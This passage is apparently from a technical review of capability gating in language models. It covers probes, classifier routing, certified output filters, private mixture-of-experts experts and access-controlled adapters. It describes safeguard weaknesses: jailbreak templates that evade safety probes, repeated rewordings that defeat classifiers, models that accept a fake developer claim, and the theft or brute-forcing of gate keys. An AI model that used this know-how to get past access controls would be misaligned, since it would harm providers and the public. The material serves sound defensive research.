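The experiments use a linear probe, which scores each option with a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The probe is trained on half the questions and scored once on the other half. Two comparisons give the result a scale. The lower end is the same probe trained on shuffled answers, which shows what it can achieve by memorising. The upper end is the probe's result on an ungated model whose scores for the four letters are scrambled after the forward pass. This scrambling is a pure filter, since it changes the answers but not the activations. The result for the selected gates was much closer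 to the lower end, which represents removal, than to the upper end, which represents masking.

Rauba and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. To simulate a refusal, they told it in the prompt to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. Its measured accuracy fell to near chance, but a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right judgement almost as often as the model had given it before. They then tested a gate by cutting the rank of the model's matrices. At rank 64 or below, the probe failed too, and the model's accuracy with an ordinary prompt collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that an instruction to refuse can leave the knowledge in the model, but weaker evidence that a gate can remove one capability and spare the rest.

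### What a probe can establish

A high probe score, well above the shuffled-answer control, shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about probes that flag harmful requests, because recognising such a request is different from predicting whether the model will respond safely. One of the paper's probes did predict the response well on a Llama model, but showing this took a separate test. Different methods of intervening on the activations to find out what caused the behaviour gave conflicting results.

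A low score proves less than a high one because it covers only the declared class of probes, at one layer and one position, on the questions asked. A more flexible probe might succeed where a linear one fails, and sometimes the linear probe is too weak. On chemistry questions, the probe that Vanagas and colleagues trained on their ungated model got 34.3% right, while the model itself got 47.8%. The probe recovered less from the activations than the model's own final step did, so a score near chance under a gate would have shown little. For chemistry, they looked only at how far the probe's and the model's scores fell from their starting points.

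Even after a good probe result, fine-tuning might still recover the capability. Vanagas and colleagues state that their gates don't withstand fine-tuning, and they limit their claims to users who can send requests but can't change the weights.

### Who decides the setting

A reliable enforcer applies a wrong setting just as reliably as a right one. In Rauba and colleagues' scheme, the system computes a signal s(x) from the request and whatever is known about it, and the allocator φ chooses the setting:

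g = φ(s(x))

*ComplianceGate* (2026) describes a system for regulated industries in which the signal, the decision rule and the enforcement are easy to tell apart. The signal is a classifier's estimate of how likely a request is to be complex and to contain personal data. The decision rule picks the most likely label, unless its probability is below 80%, in which case it picks "complex, with personal data". For enforcement, the system sends the request to a model that matches the label and keeps requests with personal data on local machines. The 80% threshold helps when the classifier is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. It also restricts only where an unclear request runs, and still gives that request the full capacity of the largest model. A virology gate should instead stay closed when the classifier is uncertain.

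In their experiments, Rauba and colleagues used only the prompt as the signal. One of their allocators starts each request at the lowest rank and raises the rank as long as the model is unsure of its answer. This lowers the average rank but requires extra forward passes. If used for access control, it would give anyone with a hard enough question access to the higher ranks.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it used a classifier to choose between whole models. If the classifier flags a biology request, the system re-runs it on the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology requests, including a safety margin of very likely harmless ones. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the biology requests diverted to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Where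 the company drew the classifier's boundary determined who could use Fable 5's biology capabilities, and moving it did not make the model itself any safer or more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that a block can come after the answer has started, as in van de Meer's session with Opus 5.5. If the conversation switches models at that point, the first model has already produced part of the answer.

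A gate that depends on a classifier inherits the classifier's false alarms and misses. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, acknowledges that its system may flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security, and reroute it to another model. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read the activations at the end of a prompt and predict whether the request is unsafe. The probes caught at least 96% of the harmful requests in two standard collections, but they missed many from another collection once the researchers had wrapped them in jailbreak templates. They also flagged some harmless requests that sounded risky. If such a probe controlled access to a model's virology capabilities, a template that fooled the probe would give an attacker access to them. Suppose a classifier has a 2% chance of missing each new wording, independently of the others. An attacker who tries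 fifty wordings has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once.

Prompt text can't change a setting that depends only on a verified account, but the verification has to happen outside the model. Abbas and Xu (2026) illustrate this in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. They told each of five models that the user was one of its developers, and none accepted the claim. When they then asked for a test, Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but said that the answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, though they had no records to check the answers against.

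The false verdict gave the user no new permissions. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weak, because Abbas and Xu only asked the models whether anything had changed, and the models answered no. Llama kept refusing concrete requests for secrets. If the model's verdict had controlled a gate, the gate would have opened in three of the five cases.

Signal and enforcement can be combined freely. OpenAI, for example, uses verified identity with both kinds of enforcement. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, it loosens the classifiers for approved security professionals who use GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's help page on its Daybreak program, GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model that requires its own approval.

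| What sets the access | Enforced by a filter | Enforced by changing what runs |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reading the request | Ordinary input and output filters | Fable 5 falling back to Opus 5 |
| A verified account | Looser filters on GPT-5.5 for approved users | GPT-6 Cyber, Huang and Singh's private experts |

Identity checks can also fail, for example when an account is stolen or an approved user has bad intentions. But an attacker can't cause these failures by rewording a prompt, and a provider can investigate them one account at a time.

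### Is a gate always the stronger method?

Rauba and colleagues argue that gating differs in kind from filtering. A filter selects from the texts that the underlying model can produce, so good behaviour after filtering can't show that the model lacks the capability. If the model produces a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, n tries yield at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. They say that repeated attempts can't recover a gated capability unless the system grants more access.

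The first part of this is right, and the masking gap measures it. The calculation about repeated tries is less decisive because it uses the unfiltered model's p, while customers receive filtered text. If p is 1%, three hundred tries on the unfiltered model have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. With a filter that catches 99% of harmful answers, the chance that at least one reaches the customer is 3%.

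The same calculation applies to a gated model. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, a gated model can in principle produce any text. The gate can make a harmful answer much less likely, but only tests show how much. The public parameters may already be good at the task. Rauba and colleagues also say that adaptive prompting may bring suppressed capabilities back.

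Some filters, meanwhile, come with a proof that covers every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a large model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on permitted material, such as medical questions and answers. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x. The system releases it only if L doesn't find it too much more likely than G does:

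log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in y and k sets the strictness. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times, and then the system abstains. In each round, the system can release y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y), so the chance of releasing it in that round can't exceed this amount either. Over T rounds, the probability M(y|x) that the whole system outputs y satisfies

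M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. If G gives each token of a ten-token forbidden text a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰, and with k = 3 and T = 5 the limit is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A service that handled ten requests a second, all of them attacks aimed at this text, would release it on average at most about once every sixty years.

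L still does all its computation here, so the filter's guarantee covers only the output. It limits the probability of one exact text at a time, but a harmful idea can be worded in a vast number of ways. Emde and colleagues can't add up the limits for all of them, so in practice they check the worst case in a finite sample of forbidden texts. The method suits a service with a narrow purpose, since the guide must assign high probability to permitted answers and low probability to forbidden ones without seeing the question. Training such a guide would be much harder for a general assistant that may discuss everything except advanced virology.

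A filter therefore gives the better guarantee when the provider can specify the forbidden output, such as a leaked password or anything outside a hospital chatbot's subject. It is also the better choice when the public parameters already have the capability, because closing a gate on an extra module then changes little. A filter may also be better when the problem is a behaviour, such as toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing texts about biological threats from the training data durably kept that knowledge out of a model, but that similar removals did not durably prevent toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. If leaving material out of training doesn't prevent a behaviour, switching off the module trained on that material may not prevent it either.

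A gate gives the better guarantee when a provider can't list the dangerous outputs but can confine the capability to separate parameters, show by testing that the model performs badly at it without them, and limit access to verified accounts. When a request lacks access, those parameters take no part in the computation, even if nobody thought to test that prompt.

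## Checking authorization before a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer already selects a few experts for each token, and a provider can use this selection for access control by adding experts for a restricted capability and removing them from the candidates whenever a request lacks permission. Huang and Singh built private experts for tool use this way and call the method Policy-Masked Private Experts.

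### Training the private pool

They started with a finished model and added 16 experts to each of its last two layers, along with new router parameters to score them. The new experts had the same architecture as the existing ones. Everything in the original model stayed frozen, including attention, the public experts and the public part of the router.

Each training example paired a request that called for a tool with the correct call. The two layers had to use the private pool on every example. Training minimised the usual next-token prediction error. Huang and Singh checked that every private expert processed some tokens and received a nonzero gradient, since an expert that never runs learns nothing. They also compared the public model's fingerprint, a short code computed from its parameters, before and after training to confirm that the model had not changed.

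They did this with two open models. Validation loss is the prediction error on examples held back from training.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with private experts, counting from 0 | 46 and 47 | 25 and 26 |
| Private experts per layer | 16 | 16 |
| Trained parameters | 151,060,480 | 276,889,600 |
| Training examples | 8,524 | 1,024 |
| Training tokens | 16,084,443 | 1,602,789 |
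| Training runs | 3 | 1 |
| Validation loss, before → after | 0.98 → 0.57 | 1.39 → 0.91 |

Each private expert adds 4,720,640 parameters to the Qwen model. Of these, 4,718,592 are in three matrices with 2,048 × 768 entries each. The other 2,048 are the expert's row in the router, which the layer multiplies by a token's vector to get the expert's score. The private pool adds about 0.5% to the model's 30 billion parameters. The three Qwen runs began from different random values, and their final losses differed by less than 0.0002.

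An authorized request uses the private experts instead of the public ones in those two layers, so the private experts must do the layers' ordinary work as well as the restricted task. With an untrained private pool behind the same gate, the model scored lower than the public model on both Qwen benchmarks where Huang and Singh tested this.

The last layers may be the easiest place for such a replacement. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) switched off the 40% of experts with the smallest weights in different parts of a related Qwen model and had the model translate computer programs. When they switched off experts in the last ten of its 40 layers, 80 of 100 translations were the same as the full model's or close to them, compared with 64 when they did so in the first ten.

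But a layer that tolerates missing experts may not be a good place to store knowledge of virology. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined what individual experts do and found that, roughly, experts in early layers join pieces of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve knowledge of a subject, and the last ones enforce formatting. A tool call has to follow a strict format, so the last two layers may suit it unusually well. Huang and Singh tested no other kind of capability.

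### Adding minus infinity

When a request arrives, the server reduces the trusted metadata to one bit τ, which is 1 for allow and 0 for deny. In each layer with private experts, the router computes a score zₑ for every expert e, and the server adds a mask:

mₑ(τ) = 0 if τ = 1 and e is private, or if τ = 0 and e is public

mₑ(τ) = −∞ otherwise

Only then does the layer pick the k experts with the highest values of zₑ + mₑ(τ). Take a layer with two public and two private experts, k = 1, and these invented scores for one token:

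| Expert | Router score | After the mask, deny | After the mask, allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −∞ |
| Public 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −∞ |
| Private 1 | 3.0 | −∞ | 3.0 |
| Private 2 | 0.5 | −∞ | 0.5 |
| Expert that runs | – | Public 2 | Private 1 |

Under deny, the layer runs Public 2 although Private 1 has the highest score. If the user found a wording that raised the score of Private 1 to 3,000, the layer would still run Public 2, because minus infinity plus any finite number is minus infinity. Similarly, the mask would make an authorized request run a private expert even if the next token gave Public 2 a score of 5.

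The permitted pool must contain at least k experts. If it has fewer, an ordinary top-k routine fills the remaining places with experts outside the pool, whose scores are minus infinity. Softmax gives them a weight of zero, but the server may still run them. Pools of 16 are large enough for both models, which normally select eight and six experts per token.

### Why a penalty or a trained preference is weaker

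A finite penalty is less reliable than a mask because an expert with a high enough score can still be selected. Sharma and colleagues tried both methods while looking for experts that a model could do without. Their hard mask lowered an expert's score to a very large negative number, and they checked that the layer never selected a masked expert before trusting any result. They also tried penalties of 2 and 5, which made selection rarer but did not rule it out. In the example above, a penalty of 2 would lower Private 1's score from 3.0 to 1.0, and Public 2 would run instead. But if another token gave Private 1 a score of 4.5, the penalty would only lower it to 2.5, and the private expert would run for a user without permission.

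Applying the mask after the selection causes other problems. If the server runs the chosen experts and then multiplies the private experts' outputs by zero, those experts have already processed the request. If it drops the private experts before they run, the layer has fewer experts than it needs, and in the example it would have none.

A provider could also train the router to send only certain text to the private experts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained routers to direct hazardous text to dedicated experts and keep general text away from them. On one model, the dedicated experts still received 20% of the routing weight on general text. A learned router cannot enforce authorization, because its scores depend on text the user can choose.

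### What the server has to get right

The mask restricts access correctly only if the bit that sets it is correct. Huang and Singh's access check denies any request whose trusted metadata is missing or malformed, which engineers call failing closed. If the identity service breaks down, the biosecurity laboratory temporarily loses its virology access, but the anonymous user doesn't gain any.

Servers also process many requests in a batch. If eight requests alternate between authorized and unauthorized users, a single setting for the batch would be wrong for four of them. Huang and Singh therefore give each row of the batch its own bit and mask in every layer with private experts. They also count expert selections by row and layer, because a total for the whole batch could fail to show that a private expert ran for the wrong row.

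Stored keys and values need the same separation. In the Qwen model, the private experts in layer 46 run after that layer's attention, so they can first affect the stored entries in layer 47. The experts in layer 47 affect only the final scores for the next token. Reusing a cache could therefore leak private results to an unauthorized user only through the entries of layer 47, one of the model's 48 layers. A log of which experts ran would not show this leak, because no private expert would run during the unauthorized request. The cache labels prevent the leak by recording the access decision, the model version and the fingerprint of the private experts.

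The complete procedure for a request is as follows:

1. Verify that the model and the private experts are the approved versions.
2. Turn the trusted metadata into one bit per row, with deny as the default.
3. Reject any cache whose label doesn't match the request.
4. Mask the forbidden pool in each layer with private experts, then select the top k.
5. Record the layer, row, token, selected pool and access decision.
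6. Clear the stored state before the next request or test.

Huang and Singh tested these rules with forged, missing and mixed permissions, and no private expert ran for a denied request. The guarantee still depends on ordinary software, including the identity service, the code that builds the masks and the cache manager, though not on the language model's judgement. Security engineers call this software the trusted computing base, meaning the systems that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A bug in the cache manager, for example, could defeat the gate.

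### One expert for each group of data

Huang and Singh tested a single private tier. An earlier system handles many, but it was designed to protect training data. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, consider a company that trains a programming assistant on its own code. Each employee may read only some of the code repositories, and the assistant shouldn't reveal the others to that employee. The researchers divide the data into groups called security domains and train a separate expert on each.

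Their goal is non-interference. Let a be the set of domains that a user may access, and let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of all possible outputs for the prompt x from a model trained on the data D. For any two data sets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a, non-interference requires

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every prompt x

In the company's case, replacing every forbidden repository with something else would not change the employee's outputs. Blocking the forbidden experts is not enough to guarantee this, because a router trained on all the repositories could still reveal something about the forbidden ones through its choice among the permitted experts.

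Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose experts without a router trained on all the data. When the user doesn't name a domain, one of their methods turns the beginning of the input into a vector with BERT, an older public language model. It compares this vector with an average vector for each permitted domain, which gives a similarity φ. Experts trained on more data tend to be better, so the method adds a bonus:

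φ′ = φ + λS

where S is the domain's share of the training examples in all permitted domains. Suppose λ is 0.4, as in the experiments. A domain with a similarity of 0.70 and 10% of the examples gets 0.74, while one with a similarity of 0.60 and 40% of the examples gets 0.76 and ranks higher. Forbidden domains don't count towards the total from which S is calculated, so their size can't influence the ranking.

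The system then runs the best three experts and averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that predicted the preceding text well. In the main experiments, each expert was a set of small blocks added to an existing model, one in every layer.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the actual text. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. On text from 50 Reddit communities, the public GPT-2 model averaged 55.5, and a version trained on all the communities without access control averaged 29.8. The model with access control reduced perplexity relative to the public model by an average of 38% when every domain was permitted and 11.5% when one was, while the version without access control reduced it by 48%. On 79 code repositories in five programming languages, the reduction was 44 to 62% with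 every domain permitted and about 75% without access control.

The design added at most 1.9% to the time per request and 13% to the memory used on each processor. However, these figures come from running the three experts on three processors at once, while the ordinary model needed only one. Merging the three experts into one would save hardware, but it reduced the improvement on the Reddit data from 38% to 29%.

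When the researchers removed access to the domain that the test text came from but left many others available, the best improvement was only slightly smaller, with a gap of about 8% on Reddit and 4% on Python code. Experts trained on related material had almost made up for the missing one. This helps users but is a problem for anyone who wants to withhold a capability. Non-interference held throughout, because it protects the contents of the forbidden data and doesn't prevent a model from learning the same skill from other data.

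Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose combining users' roles with NATO security clearances. Four roles and five clearance levels, including unclassified, would need 20 experts. They suggest setting a forbidden expert's score to zero. This would work only after softmax, because a score of zero before softmax still produces a positive weight (exp(0) = 1). They did not test the design.

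### Leaving out a data owner's expert

FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a similar idea to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), contributors can decide who may use their data and when, and can deactivate it at any time.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then receives a copy and adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The owner trains only this new expert and its router row, while the public expert and attention stay frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts can work together later without having been trained together. The full version has the public expert and seven others in each layer, with 37 billion parameters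 in total. Four experts per layer are active for each token, or about 20 billion parameters.

Each expert's router row starts as the average vector of some of its owner's documents. The operator combines the experts by stacking their rows into one router, and leaves an expert out by deleting its row. The operator can also exclude an expert from a single request by setting its router score to minus infinity. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks.

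They state that removing an expert completely removes the influence of its data. This is convincing for experts that owners have trained separately and then combined. But the researchers also describe an optional step that uses public text to adjust all the router rows together while every expert is present. The remaining rows then depend slightly on an expert that the operator may later remove, so the result wouldn't meet Tiwari and colleagues' stricter standard. An operator who needs strict separation could skip this step, which raised the average score on 31 tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4.

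If a data owner's expert is left in, the model may reproduce the owner's data. Shi and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on the data.

### What the public parameters already know

A closed gate withholds only what the private experts add to the public model. In FlexOlmo, removing the private experts would withhold a lot of mathematics but very little news writing. The public model scored 8.2 in mathematics, compared with 48.5 for the full model. On writing news, it scored 76.0, compared with 80.7, even though the researchers had used a classifier to remove news from the public training data.

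A large public model is likely to know a good deal about advanced virology already, and that knowledge is spread out. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searched existing models for experts that hold an unusually large share of the neurons tied to only one subject. Such experts made up 13 to 23% of all experts, depending on the subject, and contained 66 to 83% of these neurons. A provider that masked all of these experts for one subject would lose a large part of the model and still leave some of the subject's neurons available.

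Jin and colleagues tried to move existing knowledge out of the public parameters. They froze attention and added eight experts to every mixture-of-experts layer of three models. Each added expert began as a copy of an existing expert that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text. Training on hazardous text changed only the added experts. On general text, a mask of minus infinity hid the added experts, so the original experts were trained to work without them and gradually lost hazardous knowledge that their training no longer reinforced.

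The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Their cleanup step changes the remaining experts so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations and general text produces nearly the same activations as before.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
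| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Added experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Added experts removed, after cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Added experts put back, after cleanup | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

Removing the added experts took away only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing in the first two models, and a sixth in Gemma. The rest remained in the original experts, attention and other shared parts.

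With the cleanup, the same arrangement separates authorized from unauthorized users far better. Where Jin and colleagues compared masking the added experts with deleting them, accuracy was the same within one standard error, so a provider could open and close this gate for each request. Much of unauthorized users' low score comes from the cleanup, which by itself reduced the original models' accuracy to between 33% and 49%. The added experts restore the knowledge for authorized users.

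The cleanup also changes parameters that everyone uses. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Qwen model fell from 82.4% to 77.2% with the added experts removed, and most of the loss was in biology and health. Authorized users also got worse results, especially with Intern-S2, which recovered only to 61.9% on WMDP-Bio with the added experts restored. A provider that freezes the public model avoids these losses, but unauthorized users keep access to all the knowledge already in that model.

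## Switching adapters on and off for each request

A low-rank adapter also leaves the original model frozen, and a provider can add one to any transformer, with or without experts. The adapter adds a correction BAx to the output of a frozen matrix W, and the server withholds the adapter from a request by leaving out that correction.

### One base model, many adapters

A server can hold W in memory once, together with a small pair Aᵢ and Bᵢ for each adapter i. It multiplies the vectors of a whole batch of requests by W and then adds the right correction to each. For request j with adapter i, the output is

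hⱼ = Wxⱼ + BᵢAᵢxⱼ

Suppose three requests have the same input x = (1, 3), and W is the matrix from the earlier LoRA example, so Wx is (2, 3). The biosecurity laboratory is allowed to use a virology adapter, whose correction is (2, −2), and gets (4, 1). Another customer is allowed to use a tool adapter, whose correction is (0, 2), and gets (2, 5). The anonymous user has no adapter and gets (2, 3). The server can process all three requests in the same batch.

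Many adapters change the attention matrices from the first layer on, so nearly all of a request's stored keys and values depend on which adapter was active. The server therefore has to label each cache with that adapter, as Huang and Singh do for private experts.

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) describe how an access policy can choose the adapter. They train one adapter for each security domain, a collection of records that require the same credentials. When a user logs in, the system around the model turns the user's credentials into a list of permitted domains and attaches this list to every query as trusted metadata. A table then maps each domain to its adapter.

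They define access control as correct if every response uses only the adapters for permitted domains and the parameters that all users share. They prove that their designs meet this condition as long as users can't tamper with their credentials.

### Choosing among the permitted adapters

A user may be allowed to use many more adapters than one question needs. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) chooses among them by subject. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance employee at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The system can use an adapter trained on patient records for the cardiologist and one trained on payroll and supply costs for the finance employee.

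To choose an adapter for each query, AdapterSwap uses a small public language model to turn the query into a vector of 768 numbers. It keeps the directions that best separate the adapters' training texts and estimates how well the query fits each adapter. It removes every adapter that the user is not allowed to use, then selects the best match from the rest.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on text from 21 websites, with one adapter per website and four base models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model read the first half of a document, and the researchers measured its perplexity on the second half, both with every adapter available and with the adapter for the document's own website removed. They also tried averaging the two or three best-matching adapters.

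| Model | Best match, all adapters available | Best match, right adapter removed | Average of best two, all available | Average of best three, all available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Removing the right adapter made the predictions much worse. But the test documents were in the adapters' training data, and most of the advantage seems to come from memorizing those documents. In another experiment, the researchers deleted documents from the training data and retrained the adapter on the rest of the website. With the right adapter on, perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. The results are therefore good evidence that removing an adapter can withhold private records, but weak evidence that it can withhold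 a general skill.

AdapterSwap's selection step also does not meet the non-interference requirement set by Tiwari and colleagues. It learns the separating directions from samples of every adapter's data, including data that a given user may not access, so restricted texts can slightly influence which permitted adapter it picks. An organisation could avoid this by fitting the selector separately for each access profile.

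Sun and colleagues cite a related system, AC-LoRA, which its title describes as an "(almost) training-free" method of access control for models that handle several kinds of data.

### Testing whether the right adapter is on

Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit that needs only the model's responses. The auditor sends the same question twice, once as a user who may access its domain and once as a user who may access only other domains. Let relv(q, S) be a score between 0 and 1 for the response to question q when the set of domains S is active. The system has an access advantage of α if, on average over questions from the domains in Sᵤ,

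E[relv(q, Sᵤ) − relv(q, Sᵥ)] ≥ α, where Sᵤ and Sᵥ have no domain in common

For example, if the model answers 60% of chemistry questions correctly with the chemistry adapter and 35% with the biology adapter, the advantage is 0.25. When the researchers score answers by exact match, they consider an advantage above 0.2 sufficient evidence that the access control works.

Two indices measure the advantage. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is the average absolute difference in answer quality. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) relies on membership inference, an attack that uses a model's output probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. With one domain's adapter active, the auditor checks how well the attack separates that domain's training records from those of other domains. A DDI of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

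The researchers trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on science questions, hazardous knowledge, general facts and news articles. With one adapter active, the average DDI was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every attack and data set. The UGI reached about 0.5 on the general facts and was smaller on the other data sets.

The DDI can reveal some mistakes in enforcement. If the server also ran a forbidden adapter, the records used to train that adapter would look familiar too, and the DDI would fall. The UGI is harder to interpret because it compares two adapters and ignores the sign of the difference. A biology adapter that made chemistry answers worse would raise the UGI even if the chemistry adapter had added no knowledge. Neither measure shows what the base model can do without an adapter, which matters most for the anonymous user.

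In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) interpret the DDI in the opposite way. They treat any value above 0.5 as a privacy weakness, and their combined adapters scored about 0.61. The two interpretations suit different purposes. An auditor wants to recognise the active adapter from its behaviour, but a hospital may not want even an authorised user to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

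### When a user is entitled to several adapters

The laboratory might need the virology adapter and the tool adapter in the same request. If the server adds both corrections from the example, it gets (2, −2) + (0, 2) = (2, 0), and the output is (4, 3). If it averages them, the output is (3, 3). In both cases the corrections cancel in the second entry, so the tool adapter loses its whole effect. Real adapters can also interfere in less obvious ways, because each one changes the inputs that the other receives in later layers, and neither was trained on such inputs.

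Jayaraman and colleagues compare three designs. Activate runs all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs. Merge combines them into one adapter in advance. Union trains a new adapter on the combined data from all the permitted domains. The table gives the UGI on Llama-3.1-8B for users with access to two domains, with answers scored by exact match.

| Design | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Science (GPQA) | General facts (SimpleQA) | News (RCV1) |
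|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Merge | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Union | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Several of these gaps are below the 0.2 threshold, although no forbidden adapter ran. On GPQA, merged adapters had a gap of only 0.05, but one of the membership attacks gave a DDI of 0.93. The researchers attribute the small gaps to interference, which made the authorized answers worse. An auditor who relied on the UGI alone could mistake poor adapters for a failed gate.

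AdapterSwap found a similar problem with averaging adapters. The right adapter was among the best three matches in 93 to 95% of cases, but averaging still raised perplexity sharply. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, averaging the two best matches did worse than using a single adapter chosen after the right one had been removed. Fleshman and colleagues also confirmed that adapters can be mixed only if they start from the same random values.

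Merging can also lose information. The average of two rank-16 corrections can have a rank of up to 32, so an operator who wants a rank-16 result must discard the weaker directions. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compared this plain averaging with a method that treats the direction and size of each correction separately. With adapters from two domains merged, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.53% of general-fact questions correctly under both methods. They conclude that the geometry of the adapters does not explain most interference, but with scores this close to zero, the test could hardly have shown a difference between the methods.

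Union kept its advantage beyond four domains, whereas Activate degraded severely beyond two. But Union requires much more training, since ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations and each domain's data appears in 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations. Revoking access is also harder with Merge or Union. If a user loses one of two domains, the server must switch that user from the combined adapter to one without the revoked domain.

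### A key in the prompt or a record outside it

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system in which an authorized prompt starts with a secret key of 20 letters and digits. The organisation's private tokenizer turns the whole key into one token, which the public vocabulary doesn't contain.

LOCKET runs the model twice. In the first pass, no adapter is active, and a small trained network uses the activations at the key's position to pick an adapter for the second. If the key is correct, the network picks a revealing adapter, trained on the original private text. If the key is wrong or missing, it picks a defended adapter, trained on the same text with personal details masked. The server then removes the key and runs the model with the chosen adapter to produce the answer.

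LOCKET's network bases its choice on much less input than a router that reads the whole prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the key's position depend on the token there and a fixed start marker, and nothing later in the prompt can affect the choice. This let the researchers test all 128,259 tokens in a vocabulary at that position, and only the key selected the revealing adapter. The network also selected the correct adapter for 3,922 test prompts, which included jailbreaks and misplaced keys. An ordinary program that compares the first token with a list of valid keys could make the same decision and would be easier to check.

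To test what an attacker could learn, the researchers then hid a person's name in a text from the European Court of Human Rights and had the model rank 50 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Model | Success with the correct key | Success with a wrong key or none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |
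| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |

Users without the key still did better than chance. The network had picked the defended adapter, so their remaining success must come from that adapter, the base model or clues in the text. How well the defence works also depends on how the adapter is trained. In a membership inference test on Llama-3.2-1B, where chance is 0.5, an attacker scored 0.69 with the key and 0.63 with an adapter trained on masked text. The score fell to 0.50 with an adapter trained under differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record.

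A 20-character key is hard to guess because there are 62²⁰ possibilities, or about 7 × 10³⁵. A billion attempts would have about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of success. This assumes that attackers have to type the key as text. If a server accepted token numbers directly, an attacker could find the key by trying at most 128,259 of them.

Theft is the more serious risk. Anyone who sees the key can copy it and use it until the organisation replaces it. The organisation can revoke a key by replacing the key token and retraining the small network, without changing the base model or the adapters. This is easier than with SudoLM, where a new key requires training the model again. LOCKET also removes the key before the answering pass, so a user can't get the model to repeat it.

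| | Key at the start of the prompt | Account record outside the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone who sees the key can use it | Users can't copy the record, but a thief can use a stolen login or API key |
| Guessing | About 7 × 10³⁵ possible keys | Prompt text has no effect, so an attacker has to break into an account |
| Revoking | Replace the key for everyone who shares it | Change the record of one account |

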